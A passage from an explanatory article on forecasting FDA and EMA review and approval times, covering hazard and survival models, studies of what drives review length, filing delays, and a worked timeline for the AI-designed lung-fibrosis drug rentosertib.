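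2. By day 231 (18 October), another 40% arrive. The chance is 40 / 60, or two in three.

At filing, the median decision date was around day 144, in late July. For an application still undecided on 1 July, it is around day 198, in mid-September. The median remaining wait has fallen from 144 days to 76, but the median date is now almost eight weeks later. A company that still forecasts late July is ignoring the time that has passed without a decision.

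These chances assume that a decision comes. If the cohort's 36 applications without a decision were all still open at day 122, the chance of a decision by day 166 falls to 29%, and the chance of one by day 231 falls to 59%. The chance of clearance is slightly lower still, because some decisions are refusals.

The hazard for these applications stays close to 1% a day between days 86 and 231, so a constant hazard is a fair approximation for almost five months. The hazard then rises steeply, and the last decision came on day 275, because the company has 180 days to answer and the FDA has 90 days to review, a total of 270 days.

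Knowing how many review days the FDA has used changes the forecast far more than waiting another month does. Suppose the FDA has used 58 days, and the company announces that the agency has just received a complete response. Of the fiscal 2025 510(k)s that were undecided at about that point and later got a decision, 98% got it by FDA day 90, so a decision in the next 32 days is very likely. An outsider who hasn't heard about the response and assumes a 1% chance of a decision each day would put the probability at 28%.

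### When a drug's goal date passes in silence

Once a drug's goal date passes without a decision, the period with the highest chance of a decision is over. The forecaster should then stop using the pre-deadline hazard and expect a lower rate of decisions. If the company has announced an extension, the forecast should peak again at the extended date.

A company that has announced nothing may also have already received a decision. Suppose that, before the goal date, there is a 70% chance of approval on time, a 20% chance of refusal on time and a 10% chance that the FDA misses the date. The company would announce an approval immediately but would promptly disclose a refusal only half the time. An undisclosed refusal and a missed date therefore each start with a 10% chance, and if the company has announced nothing just after the goal date, each has a 50% chance. If the company would promptly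 disclose a refusal 90% of the time, the chance of an undisclosed refusal after the same silence is only 17%.

*Running Late*, from the trade publication Citeline, counts at least seven missed FDA deadlines in eight months. It suggests that the longer a company waits after a missed deadline, the worse the likely result.

Seven cases are too few to establish that refused drugs wait longer than approved ones. Suppose the FDA refused three of the seven drugs. If waiting time had nothing to do with the outcome, those three would still have the three longest waits in 1 of 35 such groups on average. If one refused drug had a slightly shorter wait than one approved drug, a pattern at least that strong would occur by chance about 6% of the time. Counting pending drugs as bad results would also create the pattern automatically.

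The pattern is plausible, though, even if delay does no harm. Some reviews run late because the FDA is finishing a label, and others because it has found a serious problem. Imagine 100 late applications, of which 70 will end in approval and 30 in refusal. Half of the remaining approvals come every three weeks, while half of the remaining refusals take nine weeks:

| Weeks after the goal date | Future approvals still pending | Future refusals still pending | Chance of approval |
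|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70 | 30 | 70% |
| 3 | 35 | 24 | 60% |
| 9 | 9 | 15 | 37% |

Among applications still under review, the chance of approval falls with waiting because the easier ones have already been approved, even though no individual application's prospects have changed. If refusals came faster than approvals, the chance would rise with waiting instead.

Long-pending 510(k)s also have a lower success rate, which is consistent with Citeline's finding. The 510(k) result is based on 73 cases rather than seven, but many of the failures were companies that never answered the FDA's questions, which is a different problem from a late drug decision. After a missed goal date, it is reasonable to lower the estimated chance of approval modestly as the weeks pass, rather than assume that a long silence means refusal.

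### A model with a separate deadline spike

A piecewise hazard model suits these reviews better than one smooth curve. The forecaster splits the review into periods and estimates a separate hazard for each. This hazard is the number of decisions in the period divided by the total days that applications spent pending in it. The days around the deadline form their own period, for which the forecaster can more simply use the share of pending applications that the regulator decides.

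For a drug, the model might look like this, with invented numbers:

| Period | Chance of a decision if still pending | Undecided at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Until a week before the goal date | 10% in total | 90% |
| The final week, including the goal date | 80% in total | 18% |
| The next 30 days | 2% a day | 10% |

The chance of a decision by the goal date is 82%. If 85% of those decisions are approvals, the chance of approval by then is about 70%. If the goal date passes without a decision, the chance of a decision in the next 30 days is 45%. If 65% of those later decisions are approvals, a product still under review at the goal date has about a 30% chance of approval in those 30 days. The overall chance of approval by the end of the 30 days is about 75%. Using a separate approval share for each period accounts for refusals as a competing outcome.

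For a device, forecasters should measure the periods in FDA days and use a separate distribution for the length of the hold. An outsider who can't see when the hold began or ended will do better with total days and a smoother curve.

The model requires enough past cases around the deadline. If the FDA decided eight of ten pending applications in the final week, the estimate of 80% has a standard error of about 13 percentage points. In the 2012 data, the FDA made no decisions in months eight and nine under the ten-month goal, so the estimated hazard was zero, but this doesn't mean that approval was impossible then. Using longer periods or pooling data from similar products avoids such zeros.

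A forecasting model also needs the right deadline. One fitted to standard drugs from 1993 to 1997 would have predicted a spike in approvals in month 12 and little chance of approval in month 10. After the review goal changed, approvals clustered in month 10.

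## What survival regressions found at the FDA and the EMA

Survival regressions estimate how review times have varied with features a forecaster may know, such as a company's size, the disease its drug treats and how many products it has taken to the FDA before. Carpenter's studies of deadlines used one kind, the Cox model, and his other work used survival regressions to study why the FDA approves some drugs faster than others. This research, which is mostly about drugs, finds some sizeable effects, but review times still vary a lot between similar products.

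### Turning a coefficient into days

In a Cox model, a feature multiplies the hazard by the same factor throughout the review. A coefficient of 0.22 gives a hazard ratio of exp(0.22), or about 1.25. If S₀(t) is the chance that a product without the feature is still undecided on day t, the chance for a product with the feature is:

S(t) = S₀(t)^1.25

The second product's median is the day when S(t) reaches 0.5, which happens when S₀(t) is 0.5^(1/1.25), or 0.574. So the forecaster looks up the day by which 43% of ordinary products have a decision. For 510(k)s that the radiology office received in fiscal 2025, that is about day 128 of total time, while the ordinary median is about day 144. The feature shortens the median by about 16 days and the 80th percentile by about 25 days, so a hazard ratio doesn't correspond to a fixed number of days.

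An accelerated failure-time model describes the review time T directly:

log T = a + bx + σε

Here x is the feature, ε is random variation and σ is its size. If ε follows a bell curve, T is log-normal. Raising x by one multiplies every percentile of T by exp(b). With b = −0.12, times are 11% shorter, and the radiology median again falls from 144 days to 128.

Cox and accelerated failure time models give very different predictions when there is a deadline. Half of the radiology decisions came by about FDA day 87. In a Cox model, a hazard ratio of 1.25 moves that median only about a day earlier, because so many decisions come just before day 90. The accelerated model moves it ten days earlier. For a feature that slows reviews by the same proportion, the accelerated model would put the median at about 98 FDA days, although the office made all of these decisions within 90. A Cox model is therefore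 the better choice for agency days, while an accelerated model can work well for total time.

### Why some drugs waited longer

Carpenter's 2002 article, *Groups, the Media, Agency Waiting Costs, and FDA Drug Approval*, covered about 450 drugs that the FDA reviewed between 1977 and 2000. In his theory, the agency learns about a drug while reviewing it, and approval is hard to take back. Withdrawing a dangerous drug later doesn't repair the agency's reputation, so waiting for more information has value. Waiting also has a downside, which grows when organised patients and journalists are pressing for a treatment. The FDA approves the drug once the benefits of waiting another month no longer justify the delay.

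In *Protection without Capture*, Carpenter (2004) developed this into a general model of a regulator that learns under changing political pressure. The model predicts that the hazard of approval starts near zero, rises as evidence accumulates, and eventually falls because some drugs will never meet the standard. Carpenter often used a log-normal curve, which has this shape.

The 2002 study found shorter reviews of drugs for diseases that had more media coverage or a wealthier leading patient organisation. Review time also varied with the number of patient groups, though not linearly. After controlling for clinical factors, Carpenter found no effect from the party or ideology of presidents, congressional majorities or oversight committees.

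In a later working paper, *Why Do Bigger Firms Receive Faster Drug Approvals?*, Carpenter, Feinstein and colleagues (2004) estimated that 289 more *Washington Post* stories mentioning a disease (one standard deviation) were associated with reviews 8.7 months shorter. The wealth effect was less general than in the 2002 study, as a rich patient organisation was associated with faster approval only when the FDA had already approved many drugs for the disease.

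### How the regression uses unapproved drugs

The statistics textbook *Linear Model and Extensions* (Ding, 2024) fits a Cox model to a public version of the 2002 data. This version has 408 drugs (Gandrud, 2021, *CarpenterFdaData*). The FDA had approved 262 of them, and the other 146 are censored.

Each time the FDA approves a drug, the model compares it with every drug that was still pending at the same point in its own review. Suppose the agency approves a drug in its 20th month, and two other drugs also reached 20 months without approval. Under one trial set of coefficients, the approved drug has a relative hazard of 2 and the others have 1 each. Its chance of being the one approved is then 2 / (2 + 1 + 1), or 50%. The software multiplies these chances over all 262 approvals and chooses the coefficients that maximize the product.

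If a drug had been under review for 25 months and was still unapproved when the data ended, it belongs to every comparison group up to month 25 and to none after that. An accelerated failure-time model accounts for the drug by including the probability that its review takes more than 25 months.

These are some of the results from Ding's model. The textbook doesn't explain the variables, so the descriptions rely on their names and on Carpenter's other papers:

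| Feature | Hazard ratio | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 100 more *Washington Post* stories on the disease | 1.69 | less than 0.001 |
| Orphan drug (for a rare disease) | 1.74 | 0.009 |
| President's party | 2.23 | 0.008 |
| Party with the Senate majority | 3.38 | 0.03 |
| One place later among drugs for the disease | 0.98 | 0.03 |
| 100 more drug-review staff | 1.08 | 0.32 |

Newspaper coverage is again associated with faster approval, but television coverage is not. The data seem to have no measure of patient groups' wealth, so the model can't test the finding about wealth.

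The two political results conflict with Carpenter's conclusion, but they are weak evidence of political influence. The presidency changed party only twice between 1977 and 2000. If the presidency variable marks Democratic presidents, as a similar one does in the 2004 working paper, it largely overlaps with the user-fee era, because a Democrat took office a few months after the fee law passed, and the model has no separate variable for that law. The Senate ratio is imprecise, with a 95% range from about 1.1 to 10. In the working paper, which used more drugs, no party or ideology variable was significant.

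Both kinds of model assume that unapproved drugs have the same prospects as similar drugs that have waited equally long. Carpenter and colleagues admit that this assumption "is certainly violated here", because drugs that fail are worse on average. They defend censoring by arguing that the FDA never rejects a drug permanently. Censoring is reasonable for studying which features matter, but it makes the results hard to use in a forecast. If small companies' drugs fail more often, the model counts those failures as very long reviews. An effect given in months then combines slower approval with a lower chance of approval.

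### Company size and experience

Carpenter and colleagues' working paper covered 766 drugs submitted from 1979 to 2000, though company data were available for only some of the drugs. After 15 months, the FDA had approved over 40% of drugs from companies with annual sales above $13.4 billion, compared with 15% of those from small companies. About a quarter of the small companies' drugs never got approval.

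In the log-normal model, the coefficient on the logarithm of sales was −0.068 with unapproved drugs included and −0.035 without them. The first figure means that a company with twice the sales had a review about 5% shorter (2^−0.068 = 0.954), or about six weeks less on a 30-month review.

Some of this advantage came from experience. When the researchers added the number of drugs a company had already submitted, the size coefficient fell by 31%. An increase of one standard deviation, about six past submissions, was associated with a review three months shorter. They attribute this to the FDA knowing more about companies it has dealt with often and so needing less time to trust their work.

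Companies may also learn what the FDA wants. The researchers think this explanation is less likely, partly because past submissions mattered more for merged companies, which already knew the FDA but had become less familiar to it. They don't claim to have settled the question. The answer could matter for a forecast because, if many reviewers leave, the FDA may lose its familiarity with a company that still knows the process.

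The results offer little evidence that large companies buy faster approval. Foreign companies' reviews were about two months shorter than American companies', and estimates of lobbying's effect were inconsistent. Experience also seems to have mattered less after user fees began in 1992. The coefficient on past submissions fell by half, though it was still statistically significant.

### Staff numbers and the choice of curve

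The FDA approved drugs faster when it had more reviewers, but the estimated size of the effect depends on the model. Carpenter's *Commands and Estimates* gives the calculations behind a 2003 article on FDA staffing. The data covered 843 drugs, of which the FDA had approved 523. He fitted several types of curve to the data, controlling for the company, the disease and the year of submission.

In a log-normal version, the coefficient for one more staff member was −0.0013. Adding 100 staff therefore multiplies the median by exp(−0.13), a 12% reduction from 22.2 months to 19.5. A Weibull version fitted to the same data gives a 15% reduction from 26.2 months, which is nearly four months instead of less than three. Carpenter's file lists effects in months that don't match the coefficients beside them, so these figures are calculated from the coefficients.

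The average number of staff rose during the same years that user fees and deadlines were introduced. *STATA log file for Time-Varying Covariates (TVC) Duration Model Estimations* (2004) contains calculations meant to separate their effects by letting the staff number change from month to month during each review. In a model with an indicator for the 1992 fee law, 100 more staff were associated with 9% shorter reviews, a statistically significant result. The law itself was associated with 19% shorter reviews, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 45% shorter to 21% longer.

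That result leaves open whether the law had an effect beyond staffing. The fees paid for many of the new staff, so fees and staffing rose together, and their separate effects can't be estimated precisely from these data. Newspaper coverage, which was highly significant in Ding's model, had no detectable effect in the 2004 log file. Coefficients that change this much with the other variables and the drugs in the sample are a risky basis for a forecast.

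### First drugs are faster, first devices slower

The first drug for a disease tends to get approval faster than later ones. *Early Entrant Protection in Approval Regulation* (Zucker, 2010) studied 1,080 drugs that were submitted between 1950 and 2006 and later approved. An increase of one standard deviation in the logarithm of a drug's place in the order of entry for its disease was associated with 3.6 more months of review. The likely reason is that patients press regulators less once they have a treatment.

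The effect of entry order also varies between models. Carpenter and colleagues found that each later place in the order added about 0.2 months, so the tenth drug would wait roughly two months longer than the first. The effect disappeared when they controlled for broad categories of disease. In the 2004 log file, later entry was associated with significantly longer reviews among 438 drugs with data on the company, but not among a wider group of 584 drugs.

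High-risk devices show the opposite pattern. In Ariel Stern's *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty* (2017), the first device of a type took 34%, or 7.2 months, longer to get approved than later devices of that type. These figures imply about 28 months for the first device and 21 for a later one. The study used 847 PMA approvals in 249 product codes, according to OrthoStreams' *What's the Real Reason for FDA Device Delays?* (2015).

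Stern found that approval times had little to do with how novel a device's technology was, but were considerably shorter when the FDA had published objective guidelines. An abstract of an earlier version, also titled *Innovation Under Regulatory Uncertainty*, linked the content of applications to a fall of about 40% in later entrants' approval times. The main difficulty seems to be that neither the company nor the FDA knows what evidence the application should contain. In FDAnews' *Regulatory Uncertainty Slows Approvals of Novel Devices*, Stern points out that drugs are more alike than devices and have had common rules for decades, so a company with the first drug for a disease faces less of this uncertainty.

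For AI devices, this suggests paying more attention to whether the FDA has published its evidence requirements than to how new the algorithm is. A company could use an unfamiliar kind of neural network and still know exactly which accuracy study the FDA expects. The FDA currently has no such guidance for generative devices that advise patients. *Exploring Impediments Imposed by the Medical Device Regulation EU 2017/745* also treats uncertainty about the technology and uncertainty about its application as separate obstacles for medical software in Europe.

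### How to build a model for the EMA

No one seems to have published a survival regression of EMA review times. The closest result is from Vokinger and colleagues, who found that clock-stops explain most of the variation in total review time, but a forecaster also needs to know which medicines have long stops.

A useful model would treat active time and clock-stops separately:

1. The active periods follow the official timetable, up to days 120, 180 and 210. The model can treat them as nearly fixed, with a separate timetable for accelerated assessment.
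2. Each clock-stop has its own accelerated failure-time equation, such as log C₁ = a₁ + b₁x + u + e₁ for the first stop and log C₂ = a₂ + b₂x + u + e₂ for the second. The features in x could include the company's experience, the number of major objections and whether the stop began after the EMA tightened its rules on extensions in July 2024.
3. The term u is the same in both equations, because a company that needs a long first stop may also need a long second one.
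4. Each stage has its own chance of withdrawal, and the final stage has a chance of a negative opinion.

The forecaster would then simulate thousands of applications and calculate the share with a positive opinion by each date. The European Commission's time must be added to this. If an application is in a clock-stop when the data end, only that stop is right-censored, and the application's completed stages still count in full.

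The shared term affects how wide the forecast should be. If the two stops have standard deviations of 60 and 30 days and are uncorrelated, their sum has a standard deviation of 67 days. With a correlation of 0.5, it is 79 days. With the shared term, an unusually long first stop also raises the forecast for the second.

Separate equations also make the results easier to interpret. Suppose a company's first application has clock-stops 20% longer than usual and the usual active time. Based on the EMA's 2023 averages, the stops would rise from 198 days to 238, and total time from 402 to 442. A regression on total time would show a 10% increase, but not that all of it came from the applicant's side. If stricter rules later shorten the stops, only the clock-stop equations need new estimates. The EMA's public assessment reports usually give the dates of the main steps, so outsiders could assemble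 much of the data.

### Explaining past reviews and predicting new ones

A feature can have a clear average effect on review time and still add little to a forecast. In Carpenter's log-normal staffing model, the residual standard deviation of log review time (σ) was still 0.73 after controlling for company and disease. If the median review time is 22 months, half of otherwise similar drugs would take between about 14 and 36 months. Adding 100 staff would raise the chance of approval within 22 months from 50% to only 57%.

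A company's experience helps more. In the 2004 log file, reviews were 23% shorter for companies with ten more past submissions. If one drug has a 50% chance of approval by some date, a similar drug from the more experienced company has a 63% chance. This adjustment is worth making if the effect is still as large as it was, but it probably isn't, given how much it shrank after 1992.

Statistical significance can't show whether a model predicts well, because it is calculated from the same drugs used to fit the model. No published study seems to have tested any of these models on drugs left out of the estimation. A simple test would be to fit a model to drugs submitted before 1990, forecast those submitted in the next few years, and compare its errors with those of a forecast based only on the recent median. A model with more than 20 variables fitted to 262 approvals, like Ding's, might well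 do worse than the median.

Projecting time trends forward is especially risky. Mercatus Center's *Effects of the Medical Device User Fee and Modernization Act* covered 67,491 510(k)s and found that review times fell by 4.5% a year from 1991 to 2002. Another 20 years at that rate would have cut them by 60%. But the study associated the device user-fee law with a small increase in review times.

A forecaster also needs a baseline to turn a Cox coefficient into a date, and the old baselines no longer apply. *How Have User Fees Affected FDA* (Olson, 2002) reports that new-drug reviews took about two and a half years on average between 1980 and 1992. The Mercatus Center gives an average of 466 days for drugs approved after 1999, with a range of 46 to 1,827. An 8.7-month effect, like the one for newspaper coverage, is impossible for most reviews that now end at a goal date of eight or twelve months.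 A forecaster should take the baseline from recent reviews and use at most the hazard ratio from the older studies.

The hazard ratio itself may change during the review. A well-known company might have a better chance of approval early on but no advantage in the week of the deadline, when the FDA makes nearly all its decisions. This would violate the Cox model's assumption of proportional hazards. The usual test for such violations can mislead if the model uses the wrong functional form for a feature. The political scientist Luke Keele raised this problem, and Metzger's *Proportionally Less Difficult?* (2022) re-examined it with simulations.

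The drug results apply to AI devices only if the same causes operate in device review. Carpenter's review times run from first submission to approval, so they include the months between review cycles. An experienced drug company might be faster mainly because it needs fewer cycles. For a 510(k), experience could plausibly mean fewer questions and a shorter hold, since most of the variation is in applicant days. More FDA staff would probably help less, unless they also led to fewer questions. There is also little reason to expect newspaper coverage of a disease to speed up the review of image-analysis software.

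The experience effect would be the easiest to test on AI devices. Forecasters could compare each company's first clearance with its later ones, within the same specialty and type of 510(k), so that quick Special 510(k)s don't inflate the effect.

Stern's 34% is more relevant here because it concerns devices, but it comes from PMAs, a route few AI devices take. It could help with a forecast for the first AI device of its type to go through that route, if the reference class consists mostly of followers. For a De Novo request, adding 34% would count the same delay twice, because every device in that reference class was also the first of its type.

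## From planned filing to public announcement

All the review times so far start when the regulator receives an application. Many forecasting questions are asked earlier, when a company has only announced a plan to file or has just begun the trial that the application depends on. The review is then one of several stages, and often not the longest. A decision can also take months to become public.

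### How often companies file on the date they give

A company that wants the EMA to assess a new medicine sends a letter of intent about seven months before it applies, giving its planned application date. The agency uses these dates to reserve assessors. According to the EMA, only 35% of applications arrived on the planned date in 2023, and the share was between 30% and 40% in each year from 2018 to 2022.

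The 35% is a little too low for a forecaster's purposes. Slides that EMA (2024) presented at a workshop give the counts, and 39 of 112 applications were on time. But 18 of the 112 were unplanned arrivals, missing from the forecast the agency had made in December 2022. The other 94 turned out like this:

| What happened to applications planned for 2023 | Number | Share of the 94 |
|---|---|---|
| Filed on time | 39 | 41% |
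| Filed late, but in 2023 | 23 | 24% |
| Postponed to 2024 or 2025 | 22 | 23% |
| Withdrawn | 10 | 11% |

A company that stated a filing date had about a 41% chance of meeting it and a 66% chance of filing by the end of the year.

Among applications that slipped but still arrived in 2021, 26 had a known delay. Half of those were one or two months late, and the longest delay was eight months. These figures exclude applications that slipped into a later year, so they understate the typical delay. One company in the slides first planned to file in November 2019. It changed the date ten times, starting about five weeks before the first deadline, and had still not filed in mid-2024.

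The EMA then tried to get more companies to file on time. In its *H2-25 MAAs pipeline monitoring exercise* (2026), it contacted every company whose letter gave a date between June and December 2025, told them it was tracking them, and asked them to confirm their plans. It fixed a list of expected applications in early June and compared it with what arrived each month. Of these applications, 57% were on time and another 8% were late but arrived within the year, compared with 48% and 13% in the same months of 2023.

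The 57% should be compared with the 48% rather than the 35%, because a forecast made in June looks at most seven months ahead, while the 35% came from a forecast made in December for the whole following year. The gain may also be partly luck, since the nine-point difference has a standard error of about ten points if each period had about 50 planned applications. But a new fee may have brought some real improvement. Since January 2025, companies have had to pay it each time they move a filing date more than 60 days from the one in their letter, according to the workshop report from EMA (2024). The agency's focus group has no plans for another round of monitoring (Day (2026)), so similar figures may not appear for some time.

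Companies also give little warning of delays. In the 2025 exercise, the average notice of a first delay was 51 days, with a range of 3 to 146, and more than 60% of notices came less than 60 days ahead. A company's silence about a delay three months before its filing date is therefore only weak evidence that it will file on time.

More than 90% of companies answered the EMA's reminder, but only 73% of those that changed their date explained why. The most common reasons were regulatory or procedural, including waiting to align the application with one for the FDA, responding to late advice from European assessors, and delays inside the company. The EMA suspects that many of these internal delays came from poor planning. Other companies were waiting for trial results, had manufacturing problems or had changed their business priorities.

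Some delays have less to do with planning. In a case from the workshop report, the FDA would accept an application based on a trial with no control group, but the EMA's committee wanted a randomised trial. The company had to wait for another study's results and postponed its European filing three times. When a trial ends only after a set number of deaths or relapses, nobody can know the exact filing date in advance.

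A forecast can account for the filing stage by weighting the chance of approval for each possible filing date by how likely that date is. Suppose a medicine would have a 60% chance of approval by some deadline if the company filed on time, a 20% chance if it filed later that year, and no chance otherwise. Using the 2023 shares for on-time and later filing, the overall chance is 0.41 × 60% + 0.24 × 20%, or about 29%, compared with 60% for a forecaster who assumed the company would file on time.

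### Applications that fail the first check

Even after a company files, the regulator may not accept the application for review. These are the shares that failed the FDA's first acceptance check, from the agency's quarterly tables (FDA):

| Fiscal year of receipt | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 510(k)s | 20.5% | 5.4% | 7.2% | 8.7% |
| 510(k)s at the radiology office | 8.5% | 2.6% | 3.4% | 4.6% |
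| 510(k)s at the office for eye, anaesthesia, breathing, ear and dental devices | 44.4% | 9.6% | 13.0% | 16.2% |
| De Novo requests | 30.1% | 14.3% | 10.6% | 6.5% |

The 510(k) rate fell sharply after the FDA began requiring an electronic template in October 2023, the first month of fiscal 2024. The template is probably the main reason, since it prompts the applicant for each required part. The rate has risen in both years since, but it is still less than half what it was before the requirement, so the 2023 rate is a poor guide to a filing today.

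Failing the check usually only delays an application. By June 2026, the FDA had accepted 243 of the 281 applications from fiscal 2025 that failed at first. The tables don't give the length of the delay. If it is typically a month, failed checks add only about two days to the average 510(k), and a forecaster can ignore them unless the deadline is close. For a radiology device that would otherwise be cleared two weeks before the deadline, the risk of failing the check lowers the chance of clearance by the deadline by about three percentage points.

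### After the decision

In the European Union, an EMA opinion still needs the Commission's decision, which took a median of 57 days in the Swissmedic evaluation. If the EMA recommends a medicine on 1 June, authorisation will most likely come in late July. A question about authorisation by 30 June would probably resolve as no, even though eventual authorisation was hardly in doubt.

This gap should shrink. The EU's new pharmaceutical law speeds up the Commission's step as well as the EMA's, according to Pharma Focus Europe's *European Commission and Parliament reach landmark political agreement*. But EMA's *Reform of the EU pharmaceutical legislation* describes a transition period until 2028, so 57 days is still a reasonable starting point for opinions issued soon.

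Publication can take much longer. UpDoc's June 2026 announcement about its insulin app came six months after the FDA cleared it. The FDA's order on software for measuring medical images took more than three years to appear in the Federal Register.

The drug decisions that go unannounced are mainly refusals. If the question depends on a particular public record, the forecast needs an extra stage for the time that record takes to appear.

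### Rentosertib's timetable

Rentosertib is a pill for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs and usually kills within a few years of diagnosis. Insilico Medicine used AI to choose the drug's target, an enzyme called TNIK, and to design the molecule. On 9 September 2026, Insilico Medicine (2026) announced that the first patient had received a dose in its Phase 3 trial, the large trial that normally comes before an application for approval. The lead investigator, Zuojun Xu, expected approval to take three to four years if things go well.

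The company's own timetable is more detailed. In July its chief executive told reporters that AI speeds up the work before human trials, but that after this "you're moving with the speed of traffic". Proffitt (2026), in *Insilico Medicine Launches Phase III Trial for AI-Developed Drug*, gives the planned dates:

| Step | Planned date | Months since the first patient |
|---|---|---|
| Last patient enrolled | November 2028 | 26 |
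| Last patient finishes 52 weeks of treatment | November 2029 | 38 |
| First results | December 2029 | 39 |
| Application | March 2030 | 42 |
| Approval | September 2030 | 48 |

The date in the second row follows from the length of the trial, and the others are the company's.

The planned review takes six of the 48 months, while enrolment takes 26. To recruit 320 patients in that time, the company needs about 12 a month. It expects to use about 50 sites, so each would have to enrol an average of 6.4 patients. Its Phase 2a trial enrolled 71 patients at 22 sites, or 3.2 per site (Insilico Medicine, 2026).

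If patients arrived at random at a steady 12 a month, chance would hardly affect the total enrollment time, which would have a standard deviation of about a month and a half. But nobody knows the rate yet. Sites can open late, and patients may prefer other trials or the drugs already on sale.

The timetable also doesn't show which regulator will decide first. The trial's three leading investigators all work in China, so the first application will probably go to the Chinese regulator, and the FDA might want further evidence from other countries. The forecast below is for the first approval by any regulator.

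### Giving each stage a range and a chance of success

Suppose the company's planned duration for each stage is a fair median, neither optimistic nor pessimistic. That is generous, given how often companies miss a filing date only seven months away. The ranges around those medians are assumptions:

| Stage | Possible durations in months | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Enrolment | 18 (30%), 26 (40%) or 38 (30%) | |
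| Follow-up | 12 | |
| Analysis | 1 (60%) or 3 (40%) | 50% for the trial as a whole |
| Preparing the application | 2 (30%), 3 (40%) or 8 (30%) | Included in the 50% |
| First review | 6 (60%) or 12 (40%) | 81% |
| Resubmission and second review | 12 more | 47% of those refused the first time |

The 50% estimate for the trial is a judgement. Across all diseases, a little over half of the drugs that enter Phase 3 have reached an application. Rentosertib's early results are encouraging. In the Phase 2a trial, patients on 60 mg once a day could breathe out 98 mL more air after 12 weeks, while those on placebo lost 20 mL. But that trial had only 71 patients, about 18 in each of four groups, and its main purpose was to test safety. Phase 3 has to show a benefit over a year. The estimate is slightly below the general rate because several late-stage trials of other drugs for this disease have failed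 in the past decade.

The review figures come partly from the Swissmedic evaluation, in which about 90% of FDA-approved drugs needed only one review cycle. Assuming that 90% of all applications are eventually approved, and 90% of those in the first cycle, the chance of first-cycle approval is 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%. Another 9% are approved in a second cycle, and 10% are never approved, either because the regulator issues a final refusal or because the company gives up. A Chinese review could differ from this American record.

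The chance that rentosertib is ever approved for this disease on the strength of this trial is then 0.5 × 0.9, or 45%.

### Why the medians don't add up

The medians of the stages add up to 48 months, which is September 2030. It seems natural to call that the median date for approval, assuming the drug succeeds. A simulation gives a later date. It works like this:

1. Draw a duration for each stage at random, using the chances in the table.
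2. Draw whether a successful application needs a second cycle, which happens 10% of the time.
3. Add up the durations and record the total.
4. Repeat many thousands of times, then read the percentiles from the recorded totals.

The possible durations form only 72 combinations. Listing them all and weighting each by its probability gives the result that a very long simulation would approach. If the stages are independent, the median is 54 months, or March 2031. Only 33% of successful cases finish within 48 months.

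The six-month difference arises because stages can run late by more than they can finish early. The analysis can take two months longer than planned but can't take less than the planned month. Preparing the application might take one month less than planned or five months more. For the total to be 48 months or less, fast stages have to offset any slow ones, and they don't save enough time. The possible second cycle increases the difference, since its median is zero months but it sometimes adds a year.

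The average total time is the sum of the stage averages, which are 27.2 months for enrolment, 12 for follow-up, 1.8 for analysis, 4.2 for preparing the application, 8.4 for the first review and 1.2 for the possible second cycle. They add up to 54.8 months, which in this case is close to the true median. A forecaster without time for a simulation will usually do better by adding averages than by adding medians, though only a simulation gives the range.

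The simulated approval date depends heavily on when enrolment finishes. In most of the cases that finish by September 2030, enrolment takes only 18 months. Assuming eventual success, the chance of approval by then is 33%. It rises to 79% if enrolment finishes in March 2028, but falls to 23% if the last patient enrols exactly on schedule, in November 2028. News that enrolment is "on track" should therefore make the forecast slightly later, even though it sounds good.

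### When one problem delays every stage

The same problem can delay both enrolment and later stages, but the calculation so far treats these delays as independent. A company short of money may open fewer sites, hire fewer statisticians and take longer to write its application. Badly run sites recruit slowly and produce messy data, which takes longer to analyse and prompts more questions from reviewers.

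The extreme case is one in which all the stages are fast together or slow together, with the same range for each stage as before:

| Months from first patient to approval, if the drug succeeds | Independent stages | Stages fast or slow together |
|---|---|---|
| 10th percentile | 42 | 39 |
| Median | 54 | 48 |
| Average | 55 | 55 |
| 90th percentile | 67 | 73 |
| Chance of taking more than six years | 4% | 30% |

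The average doesn't change, but the range from the 10th to the 90th percentile grows from 25 months to 34. When stages are independent, a slow enrolment is often followed by a review of ordinary length, so the extremes partly cancel, but a common cause makes them accumulate. Adding medians works only in the right-hand column, where a case that is typical at one stage is typical at all of them.

Real projects fall somewhere between the two columns. Enrolment and data quality are probably correlated, but a regulator's workload in 2030 has little to do with how quickly Chinese hospitals find patients in 2027. If the forecaster has no data on past projects, it is sensible to calculate both ranges and widen the independent one somewhat. Here that might give 41 to 70 months, or roughly February 2030 to July 2032.

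### Three to four years, if things go well

Xu's estimate runs from September 2029 to September 2030, and the company's timetable falls at the late end of that range. If the other stages went to plan, approval after three years would require enrolment to take 14 months instead of 26, with 23 patients recruited a month, almost twice the planned rate. The fastest of the 72 combinations takes 39 months. The assumed range may be too narrow at the fast end, but three years looks like a best case.

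Four years is possible but not the most likely result, even for a drug that works. Including the chance of failure makes a bigger difference:

| Deadline | Chance of approval if the drug succeeds | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|
| September 2030 (four years) | 33% | 15% |
| September 2031 (five years) | 72% | 32% |
| September 2032 (six years) | 96% | 43% |

These figures assume that the stages' durations are independent. If the stages were all fast or all slow together, the overall chance for September 2030 would be 27% instead of 15%, partly because only a few total durations would then be possible, and one of them is exactly 48 months. The trial's chance of success matters about as much. If it were 35% instead of 50%, the overall chance would fall from 15% to 10%, and if it were 65%, the overall chance would rise to 19%.

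This is consistent with Xu's estimate, which applied only "if things go well". If a trial succeeds, recruits on time and leads to a single short review, approval would come after about four years. But the chance of approval by then is probably between one in ten and one in four, so it would be a mistake to treat four years as the expected date.

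## When the review process itself changes

Every method so far relies on future reviews resembling past ones. Review times from fiscal 2025 are a good guide to an application filed in 2027 only if the FDA still has similar staff, rules and priorities. Changes at the agency over the last two years make that assumption less safe. Thousands of its staff left, it launched a scheme for very fast drug reviews that it has reportedly since shelved, and it has had no permanent commissioner since May 2026.

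### The prediction that staff cuts would slow reviews

Layoffs in early 2025 affected more than 3,000 FDA employees. That April, FDA Law Blog's *Reports Document FDA Review Delays* (2025) explained why the agency might miss review deadlines. Reviewers were covering for departed managers as well as doing their own work, and they had lost much of their support staff. The blog's lawyers, who handle FDA applications, had not yet seen much of a slowdown themselves, though a few applications seemed to be stalled.

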